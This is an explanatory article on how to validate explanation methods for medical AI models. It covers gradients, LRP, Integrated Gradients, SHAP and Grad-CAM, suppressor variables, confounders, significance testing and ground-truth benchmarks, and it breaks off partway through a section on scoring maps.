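# Validating explanations of medical AI models: plausibility, stability, confounders and statistical significance

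## What an explanation of a medical model is and what it can claim

Medical AI models use patient data, such as a brain scan, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a list of clinical measurements, to output a diagnosis or a risk. Many are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (the weights) tuned on data from past patients. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why a patient got a particular result. Developers therefore often add an explanation, usually an attribution map, which gives each input feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. A feature may be a pixel, a voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), a time point or a clinical variable. The map is also called a saliency map or heatmap, and the algorithm that produces it is called an attribution method. Validating an explanation means finding out whether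 to believe the scores and what one can conclude from them.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a convolutional neural network, a type of network built for images, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their MRI scans. It classified about 88% of the test scans correctly. They illustrate the use of an explanation with a scan that the network labels "Alzheimer's" with a probability of 89%. That number alone gives a doctor little to act on. Adding a coloured map that marks the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that the disease damages, seems to give a reason for the label.

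Maps like this one are common. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, describes a group of Alzheimer's studies whose maps all highlighted the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. *Parcel2Progression* (2026), which presents a newer Alzheimer's model, reports attributions centred on the hippocampus and its neighbours, a pattern it calls anatomically plausible. The pattern is plausible, but how strongly that supports a conclusion depends on where the scores come from and what the conclusion is.

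### How the methods get their scores

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for a diagnosis, given an input $x$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a feature's weight shows how much the feature matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to one particular image it behaves almost as if it were, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives:

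$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A bright voxel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the slope can jump about between two images that no person could tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

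$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

On photographs, noise of 10–20% of the image's intensity range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies brought little further improvement. These results were judged by eye, so the figures are only a starting point for an MRI scan.

Smoothing does not cure another weakness of gradients. Take a model with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For a patient with the value 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no importance to the only feature there is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. The user picks a neutral baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from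 the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. The drawback is that they depend on the choice of baseline. A voxel exactly as dark as a black baseline always scores zero, however the model uses it, which is a problem when a disease appears as enlarged dark spaces.

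Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the hippocampus map, works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and pass it down the network layer by layer, so that every layer holds the same total. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ hands each input neuron $i$ a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

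$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, a relevance of 0.8 splits into 0.6 and 0.2. Other splits would also keep the total constant. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that several rules satisfy, and Böhle and colleagues used a rule with an adjustable setting for how strongly evidence against Alzheimer's counts.

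Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then add up the weighted grids and discard negative values:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

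Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks described in the Grad-CAM paper. Software then stretches the map over the full image, which is why it looks like soft blobs. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the diagnosis.

For tables of clinical variables the usual choice is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value from game theory. Start from the average prediction over all patients, reveal one patient's features one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves when feature $i$ appears. The size of that move can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

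$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $f_S$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. In a made-up example where the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%, SHAP might assign +12 points to age, +11 to blood pressure and −3 to not smoking. Estimating $f_S$ is a problem because the model also needs values for the unknown features. A common shortcut draws these values from other patients as though all features were independent, which can give an eighty-year-old the weight of a newborn.

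A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, whereas LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the score, or its distance from a reference, among the features. Böhle and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking "which change in voxels would change the outcome most?" and "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?" Different methods can therefore give contradictory maps of the same model. Concept-based explanations score ideas that a person can name instead of single features. For example, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) measures how much stripes matter to the label "zebra".

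### One patient's map and a group's map

Each of the six methods produces a map for one input. To make a claim about a disease, researchers usually warp each scan to a standard brain, so that a given voxel is in the same place for everyone, and then average the maps from many scans.

An average of explanation maps can misrepresent individual patients. Böhle and colleagues compared two patients whom the network had classed as having Alzheimer's with a score above 90%, choosing the pair whose maps differed most. In one patient the relevance lay in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, while in the other it lay mostly in frontal areas and the superior temporal gyrus. The statement that the network uses the hippocampus is therefore true of the average but wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for the second patient. Generalizing from an individual to a group is no safer. Kim and colleagues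 point out that drawing a conclusion about a whole class from single-image maps requires examining them one by one.

In group maps, the ranking of brain regions also depends on how the relevance scores are combined. Böhle and colleagues first summed the relevance in each region, which ranked the regions mostly by size. They then divided by region size, and separately computed the ratio to the average healthy person. The ratio was the least stable of the three measures, and its top ten regions changed considerably with the LRP setting. A claim about the most important region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were combined and across which people.

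### Three claims that people rest on one map

If the hippocampus is bright on such a map, readers might conclude that the model relies on it, that it is associated with Alzheimer's, or that changing it would change the patient's outcome. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A claim of reliance is about the model alone, and the direct way to test it is to alter the input. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. When they removed the region from the images, accuracy fell to almost nothing, which is good evidence that the network had been using it. However, a scan with a region missing is unlike anything the network saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for that reason alone. Removing other regions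 of the same size gives a fairer comparison.

Whether a feature is associated with a disease is a question about patients, and it can be tested without the model. For the hippocampus, the test compares measurements from people with and without the disease who are alike in age, sex and scanner. A bright patch on an explanation map cannot replace this comparison. To infer association from the map, a reader would need a guarantee that every feature the method marks as important is statistically associated with the target. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call this the statistical association property and show that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP do not in general have it. These methods can mark a suppressor variable as important, which is a feature that carries no information about the disease but that the model uses to cancel noise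 in another feature.

The claim about outcomes requires causal evidence, ideally from a randomized trial. Editing the scan so that the hippocampus looks larger might well lower the 89%, but it would not help the patient. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about symptoms: treating one may change the model's output without changing the underlying condition. It is easiest to mistake a feature's effect on the model for an effect on the patient when the feature looks like something a doctor can adjust, such as a medication that ranks high in the explanation of a model predicting death in intensive care. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may interpret explanations based on correlation as causal. Böhle and colleagues found more relevance in the hippocampus of patients in whom it was smaller, but state explicitly that they cannot make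 a causal claim from this.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). Medical work needs slightly tighter definitions. Here, faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with medical knowledge or expert judgment. An explanation can have either property without the other. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the software, the architecture or the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

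Only plausibility can be checked directly, by asking an expert. Researchers assess faithfulness with proxies such as masking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

A heatmap can be faithful to the model without being plausible. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations among the things that heatmaps highlight, because they were correlated with the disease label in the training images. If the model uses the staples, a heatmap that marks them is faithful and useful to the developer. But Siegel and colleagues stress that without a known answer, nobody can tell whether such a heatmap accurately shows a bad model or misrepresents a good one.

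Conversely, a map can agree with the medical literature without showing what the model uses, which is harder to notice. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, trained networks on 854 dementia patients and as many matched controls, then averaged the LRP maps of the patients the networks classified correctly. This average correlated at 0.64 with a reference map of brain changes in dementia, drawn from published studies. A map from a network with randomized weights still correlated with the reference at 0.40. The researchers then hid the highest-scoring regions over 20 rounds. The classifier's predicted probability fell by roughly 0.23 on average with the real maps and by 0.002 with the random ones. The random map was therefore worthless as an account of what the dementia classifier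 uses, even though its correlation with the reference might pass for moderate agreement with the literature.

Stability guarantees neither of the other two properties. Siegel and colleagues found that LRP highlighted wide areas on both sides of the brain in tasks where only one small region carried the answer, and these false patterns recurred under several versions of the LRP rule. A program that colored the hippocampus red on every scan, regardless of the model, would be perfectly stable and also plausible. A plausible map can also be unstable. An ECG map may mark the slurred upstroke characteristic of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which the heart has an extra electrical pathway. But according to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a slight movement of a lead can shift such a heatmap drastically while the prediction stays the same. Two equally accurate networks trained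 from different seeds may also use different regions, in which case their maps should differ. This difference is not a fault in either map, but it weakens conclusions about the disease drawn from only one of them.

### Confounders and p-values

A confounder is a variable, such as scanner, hospital or age, that is related to both the input and the diagnosis and lets a model predict the diagnosis without detecting the disease. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes a well-known case in which a model for finding pneumonia on X-rays from several centres had learned to recognize images from an emergency-room device, where pneumonia was much more common. The device left a signature in its images that helped the model predict pneumonia, but this would not help in a hospital without that device. Leonardsen and colleagues tried to prevent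 such confounding by matching patients and controls on site, age and sex.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, that there is no real effect, were true. In the study by Böhle and colleagues, hippocampal volume and LRP relevance in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.56, with a p-value below 0.001 from a permutation test. This test repeatedly shuffles one set of values among the patients, which breaks any real link, and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong. For a gradient-based method on the same network, the correlation was 0.096 and the p-value 0.77, so chance alone would give a correlation at least that strong about 77% of the time. A small p-value is evidence against one specific null hypothesis, here that relevance is unrelated to volume. It is not the probability that the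 map is wrong, and it doesn't show whether the network relies on the hippocampus.

### The order of the checks

A sensible working order runs as follows.

1. State which claim the map should support: reliance, association or outcome.
2. Test the attribution method on tasks where the location of the predictive information is known in advance.
3. Retrain the model and compare the maps.
4. Change the attribution method, its settings and the software.
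5. Look for confounders and control them.
6. Test whether the remaining pattern could be chance.
7. Compare the result with medical knowledge.

If an explanation method fails on cases where the answer is known, comparing its maps across retrained models wastes computing time. A significance test run too early can also mislead, because an artifact that appears in every patient will produce a very small p-value.

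The comparison with medical knowledge comes last because it invites confirmation bias. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how readers have to supply the meaning of a saliency map themselves, favour meanings that fit what they already believe, and tend to judge explanations kindly even when the model is inaccurate. The cancer-imaging review describes an "illusion of interpretability", which is a particular risk when a map agrees with clinical intuition. For example, someone who sees the hippocampus highlighted in red on an Alzheimer's scan on the first day has little reason to go on and retrain the network five times.

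## Deciding whether the explanation is about the model or the disease

The first step is to state the claim, because an attribution map can describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the disease. A simple calculation with two features shows how.

### An uninformative feature with a large weight

Haufe and colleagues build their case on a small prediction problem that they call Example A. Let $Z$ be the diagnosis, +1 for people who have the disease and −1 for people who don't, in equal numbers. The model receives two measurements:

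$$X_1 = Z + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, variances $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, and correlation $c=0.8$. $X_1$ is the diagnosis plus noise. $X_2$ is only noise, so its values have the same distribution in sick and healthy people, and a guess at the diagnosis from $X_2$ alone would be right half the time.

$X_2$ is still worth having, because it tracks the noise in $X_1$. When $X_2$ is high, the noise in $X_1$ is probably high too, and the model can subtract it. The best linear model is

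$$f(x) = x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 \approx x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$$

where a positive result means disease. With $X_1$ alone, a model classifies about 87% of people correctly. The subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to $0.8\,(1-0.8^2)=0.288$, and accuracy rises to about 97%. So the best model puts slightly more weight on $X_2$, which carries no information about the disease, than on $X_1$, which carries all of it. $X_2$ is a suppressor variable, and with other noise levels its weight could be as large as one likes.

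For a healthy person with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1.2$, the first measurement alone suggests disease, but the model computes $0.5-1.21=-0.71$ and correctly outputs "healthy". Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the basic LRP rule, and SHAP with features treated as independent all give the same explanation: +0.5 for $X_1$ and −1.21 for $X_2$. This describes the model's arithmetic exactly, but the agreement between methods doesn't show that $X_2$ is related to the disease. A doctor might well conclude that $X_2$ is this person's strongest sign of health, when it is not a sign of health or disease.

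### Activation patterns

In 2014 Haufe and a different group of colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models, the activation pattern. Instead of reporting each feature's weight, it reports the feature's covariance with the model's output across patients:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(X_j, f(X)\big)$$

In Example A, the covariance between the two features is $c\,s_1 s_2 = 0.506$, and the variance of $X_1$ is 1.8 (1 from the diagnosis and 0.8 from the noise). Therefore

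$$a_1 = 1.8 - 1.012\times 0.506 \approx 1.29, \qquad a_2 = 0.506 - 1.012\times 0.5 = 0$$

A weight specifies how to use a measurement, together with the others, to extract the diagnosis, whereas a pattern describes how the measurements differ between people with high and low outputs. The suppressor, $X_2$, disappears from the pattern because people with high outputs have higher $X_1$ on average but the same average $X_2$.

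The pattern's score for $X_2$ is zero only because this model subtracts exactly the right amount. Developers often train models with a penalty that shrinks the weights, and a model that computed $x_1-0.5\,x_2$ would leave some noise in its output. The pattern would then give $X_2$ a score of about 0.26. That score is correct, since the model's output rises and falls with $X_2$, but it doesn't measure any relation between $X_2$ and the disease. The covariance of $X_2$ with the diagnosis is zero regardless of the model, so it makes sense to compute both this covariance and the pattern.

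### Suppressors in patient data

Haufe and colleagues give a clinical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 75. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high for the younger person but normal for the older one. A good model therefore has to subtract something for age, so an explanation of the older patient's result will list age as evidence against the disease. A reader could wrongly conclude that old age is protective.

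A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a sound model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, point out that this may happen when an explanation highlights a variable the doctor knows is unrelated to the disease. Their example is the patient's sex, when the disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of a marker for it differs between them. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe the same problem in sensor data. Their model detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region but also needs a noise probe from an unaffected region, so an explanation may highlight both.

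How strong can the effect be? Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a formula for a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

$G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In Martin and Haufe's example, 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 125. If the patient ate 25 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 91%. If the patient ate 100 grams, breakfast explains the reading completely and the probability is below 0.01%. A correct prediction therefore has to fall steeply as carbohydrate rises, and Martin and Haufe find that Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. We already know how breakfast, glucose and diabetes are connected, so we would not conclude that one big breakfast prevents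 diabetes. With an unfamiliar protein, we would lack the knowledge to rule out that kind of mistake.

The proposed fix is to add this knowledge to the calculation as a diagram of what causes what, which the user supplies. The method then treats the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them, and carbohydrate gets a score of zero. This is feasible for a handful of clinical variables, but nobody has such a diagram for the voxels of a brain scan.

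### The Statistical Association Property

A method with the Statistical Association Property, mentioned in the previous section, would never mark a suppressor like these as important. Haufe and colleagues write the property as follows, where $e_j$ is the method's score for feature $X_j$, $Y$ is the target and $\not\perp$ means "is statistically dependent on":

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

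A method may miss informative features and still have the property, so a blank map would pass. The property also doesn't require the association to be causal, so a method that highlights a confounder can pass.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a range of methods on this two-feature problem. The table shows the results for the numbers above, with the weight of $X_1$ set to 1. Every method listed above the activation pattern violates the property.

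| Method | What it measures | Result for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | −1.01 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around one patient | About −1.01 relative to $X_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP with independent features | Share of the output | −1.01 times the patient's value |
| SHAP with correlated features | Share of the output, given how features occur together | Not zero; also depends on $X_1$ |
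| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of one feature, with the other drawn independently | A line with slope −1.01 |
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling a feature | Accuracy falls from 97% to 81% |
| Pixel flipping | Loss of performance after removing a feature | Accuracy falls from 97% to 87% |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that flips the result | Includes a change in $X_2$ |
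| Activation pattern | Covariance with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among patients who share a value | A flat line |
| FIRM | Spread of that average | 0 |

The Shapley value of $X_2$ based on explained variance ($R^2$) is zero or nonzero depending on whether the user retrains the model for each subset of features.

Researchers also use tests like permutation importance and pixel flipping to judge whether other explanations are faithful. A map that highlights $X_2$ would pass such a test, because removing $X_2$ makes the model's predictions worse. So a masking test cannot show that a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease.

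The property has its own weakness because it considers one feature at a time. Suppose two genes each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and a person has the disease exactly when the two values match. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method with the property must leave both genes unmarked, and the activation pattern does give both zero. Martin and Haufe accept that one-at-a-time measures are insufficient for this reason. A feature given zero may still be relevant through such interactions, which many researchers hope to find with neural networks.

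### Evidence from synthetic images

Explanation methods can assign importance to pixels that tell us nothing about the class. In their 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues generated 8-by-8-pixel images whose right half contained no information about the class, only noise that also appeared in one of the informative corners. They scored importance maps by how well they separated informative from uninformative pixels, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Activation patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong. LIME and permutation importance levelled off around 0.6, and SHAP and LRP lay in between. Some methods, including LRP, gave the noise-only corner much more importance than the corner that held only signal.

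Those models were linear. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to tasks that require a nonlinear model. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T- and L-shaped blocks on a background, and the correct map is the set of pixels that the shapes cover. In one task, the shapes appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In another (XOR), both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign, as with the two matching genes. The researchers created suppressors by smoothing the background noise, so that pixels next to a shape share noise with pixels under it.

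The tests covered sixteen attribution methods and three types of model. Smoothed backgrounds made the maps worse in most cases, and no method was best in every test. With a smoothed background, a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model at all, beat nearly all the methods on the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two earlier attempts to extend activation patterns to neural networks, did well on the linear task and on XOR but poorly on most nonlinear tasks.

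It is less clear how much of the damage was due to suppressors. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the moving-shapes task, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 against white noise and only 0.375 against smoothed noise, so both the signal strength and the type of noise differed. Gjølbye and colleagues later fixed the signal strength in small XOR images and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every established method got worse, which is much better evidence that correlated noise causes the damage.

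Both benchmarks count importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. This is fair if the map is meant to show where the class information is, but not if it is only meant to show which pixels affect the output.

### PatternLocal

The method that held steady in that comparison was Gjølbye and colleagues' own, PatternLocal. It starts with LIME or a similar method, which approximates the network near one image by a linear model with weights $w$. It then takes the training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the image in question, and computes how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y$:

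$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{local}}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{local}}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. The estimate is in effect an activation pattern for one patient's neighbourhood. Because it is local, it can also handle interactions between features. In a three-feature XOR problem with one suppressor, LIME, a version of SHAP and the gradient all gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none and kept the two features that matter.

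On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving-shapes tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed backgrounds. It did less well on brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, where on average 97% of the importance in its maps lay outside the lesions, compared with 89% for Integrated Gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues argue for counting only the image patches that score above 0.9. By that measure, PatternLocal's highlights were closer to the lesions than any other method's, but 83% of the importance still fell outside them. The figure for Integrated Gradients was 54%, though its results varied greatly between slices.

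The researchers tuned the settings of PatternLocal and several competitors by comparing their maps with the known answers on a validation set. A hospital with real scans has no known answers, so it could not tune the method this way. PatternLocal also requires access to the training data, and the images must line up with each other, so it suits standardized brain scans better than photographs of skin. It is a promising research method, but it cannot yet settle what a clinical map means.

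### What "using a feature" means

A developer could object that the attribution methods are not at fault. The model does multiply $X_2$ by −1.01, so a map of the model ought to show it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend this position for most applications. They trained a model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features still gave body mass index some of the credit, which is wrong as a description of what the model computes. An activation pattern has the same drawback, because a feature can vary with the output without being an input.

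Chen and colleagues don't think that one kind of explanation is always better, however. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. There the correlation-aware version recovered more of the 40 genes. (It is no cure for suppressors, since the breakfast example uses the same kind of Shapley value.)

Haufe and colleagues reply that people rarely want an account of the model for its own sake. They want to find faults in it, make discoveries or choose a treatment, and for these purposes they need to know why a feature has its weight. A hiring model with a large weight on sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing an effect of sex from another feature so that its output is independent of sex. Deleting the feature would fix the model in the first case but could introduce bias in the second.

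In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained some networks on photographs in which a watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, and others on photographs in which it appeared on half of each. The first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and their AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. The second group stayed near 0.89 on every test set. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark strongly for both groups, so a developer could not use the maps to identify which networks needed repair. The methods also highlighted it for networks trained without any watermarks, which points to a separate problem, that they respond to conspicuous shapes whatever the model has learned.

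A second toy problem from Haufe and colleagues, Example B, shows where the two sides disagree. Here $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ independent of the target $Y$. The best model is $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, which always equals $Y$. Take two patients with $Y=1$. If $X_2$ is 0.3 in one and 2 in the other, then $X_1$ is 0.7 and −1, and the output is 1 for both. Across patients, the output does not depend on $X_2$, although $X_2$ has the same weight as $X_1$. But if someone changes $X_2$ from 0.3 to 2 in the first patient's record and leaves $X_1$ alone, the output rises to 2.7.

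Whether the model uses $X_2$ depends on what "uses" means. Changing this input alone changes the output, but patients with different values of $X_2$ don't get different results. The dispute is largely about which meaning readers will assume, and the three claims from the previous section (reliance, association and outcome) help to separate the two.

The objection is right when the explanation is used to decide whether to rely on the model. $X_2$ belongs on the map, and leaving it out could be dangerous. If a second hospital measures $X_1$ and $X_2$ on separate devices, so that their noise is no longer correlated, subtracting $X_2$ will no longer cancel the noise in $X_1$. The accuracy of the model from Example A will then fall to about 81%, worse than using $X_1$ alone. An activation pattern computed at the first hospital would not reveal this risk, because it is zero for $X_2$.

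The reply is right that $X_2$ has no association with the disease, however large its weight. Neither side's map supports a claim about outcomes. For the healthy person in Example A, the smallest change that flips the model's result raises $X_1$ by 0.35 and lowers $X_2$ by 0.36, but making either change in real life would not affect the disease.

### Which claim to write down and what to report

It helps to write the claim as a full sentence, without the word "important", before computing any map, because that sentence largely determines what to report. "The network's output changes when we alter the hippocampus" is a claim about what the model relies on, while "The hippocampus is smaller in patients than in comparable healthy people" is a claim about an association with the disease.

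- For reliance, report the weights of a linear model, or an attribution map for a network, together with a test that alters the input. Say explicitly that highlighted features may be suppressors.
- For association, compare the feature with the diagnosis directly. An activation pattern adds whether the model's output follows the same feature. It is easy to compute for a network too, by taking each region's covariance with the output over the test patients, though it will miss interactions.
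- For outcomes, report neither as evidence.

Quality control needs both weights and patterns because disagreements between them are informative. A feature with a large weight and a pattern near zero is probably a suppressor (or part of an interaction), and the developer should check whether its relation to the other features will hold at the next hospital. A feature with a strong pattern and no weight varies with the output, but the model does not use it. If both are large, the feature may reflect the disease or a confounder, and the developer cannot tell which from the weight and pattern alone.

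Wilming and colleagues (2021) suggest keeping only the features that a conventional attribution method highlights and that are also associated with the target. This filter is sensible for a figure about the disease, but in a safety audit it would remove $X_2$, whose failure would reduce the model's accuracy in Example A by 16 points.

Patterns estimated from real data are also never exactly zero. With 200 patients, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically differs from zero by about 0.07 by chance, so a small value needs a significance test before anyone calls the feature a suppressor.

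## Testing the attribution method on tasks with known answers

Suppose a network estimates the volume of the hippocampus from MRI scans, and its attribution map highlights the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces deep in the brain. A reader can't tell why from the map alone. The network may have learned to guess hippocampal volume from the ventricles, which tend to grow as brain tissue shrinks, in which case the map is faithful. Or the network may measure the hippocampus as intended, while the attribution method favours the ventricles because they stand out sharply from the tissue around them.

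Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the hippocampus would not help much. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a method related to Grad-CAM, points out that such outlines mark the location of an object rather than the location of the evidence a model relies on.

A ground-truth task removes most of this ambiguity. The researcher trains a network on a task where only one part of the image contains the information needed for the prediction. If the network predicts well, it must be using that part, and if the attribution map highlights a different part, the attribution method is probably wrong. Researchers can create such a task by painting artificial lesions into scans, but the network then learns to detect the artificial marks. Siegel and colleagues, who had seen attribution methods contradict each other when applied to the same multiple sclerosis network, left the scans unaltered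 and changed what the network had to predict.

### Building a target with one location

The data came from 45,760 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study that supplies brain scans along with automatic measurements of each brain. One of these measurements, left hippocampal volume, makes a poor target in its raw form because people with large heads have large brain structures in general, and age shrinks many of these structures together. Only 11% of the voxels that correlated significantly with left hippocampal volume lay in or right around the hippocampus, so a network could predict the volume quite well from other regions alone.

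The correction goes as follows.

1. Gather the other measurements of the same kind (99 for structures below the cortex, 444 for the cortex), and drop every one that concerns the target region in either hemisphere.
2. Run a principal component analysis, which summarizes these measurements as a list of patterns $p_1, p_2, \dots$ in which they rise and fall together.
3. Predict the regional measurement $y$ from the first $K$ patterns by linear regression, and keep the remainder:

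$$r = y - \Big(\hat\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\beta_k\,p_k\Big)$$

4. Choose $K$ by looking at which voxels correlate with $r$, and stop where they cluster best in the target region.
5. Train a 3D ResNet, a standard convolutional network adapted to volumes, to predict $r$ from the whole scan.
6. Blank out the region in every scan, train a new network on the blanked scans, and confirm that it fails.

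The remainder $r$ is how much larger or smaller a person's hippocampus is than expected from the rest of the brain. After the correction, 90% of the significantly correlated voxels lay in or around the hippocampus. A network given full scans reached an $R^2$ of 0.72, so its predictions accounted for 72% of the variation in $r$ between people. With the hippocampus blanked out, $R^2$ was 0.04. Siegel and colleagues repeated this for ten measurements, and the networks given blanked scans scored 0.04 or less on nine of them. The exception was the brain stem, at 0.31. These networks had trained on blanked scans from the start, so the low scores can't be due to unfamiliar images.

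The procedure has some weaknesses. Choosing $K$ by eye is subjective, and the chosen values ranged from 15 patterns for the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold deep in the side of the brain, only 52% of the correlated voxels were in or around the target.

A more basic problem is that some highlights outside the hippocampus could be faithful. Because $r$ compares the hippocampus with the rest of the brain, the rest acts as a suppressor variable, and a good network has to use it too. Blanking the hippocampus shows that the answer isn't available elsewhere, but doesn't rule out that the network also uses other regions. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in biomedical work a map should prioritize the region directly related to the target.

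### Scoring the maps

Before scoring, the researchers took absolute values, blurred each map slightly and kept only the top 1% of scores. They then used three measures.

**Relevance mass accuracy** is the share of the total score that falls inside the correct region $G$, where $R_i$ is the score of voxel $i$:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}|R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

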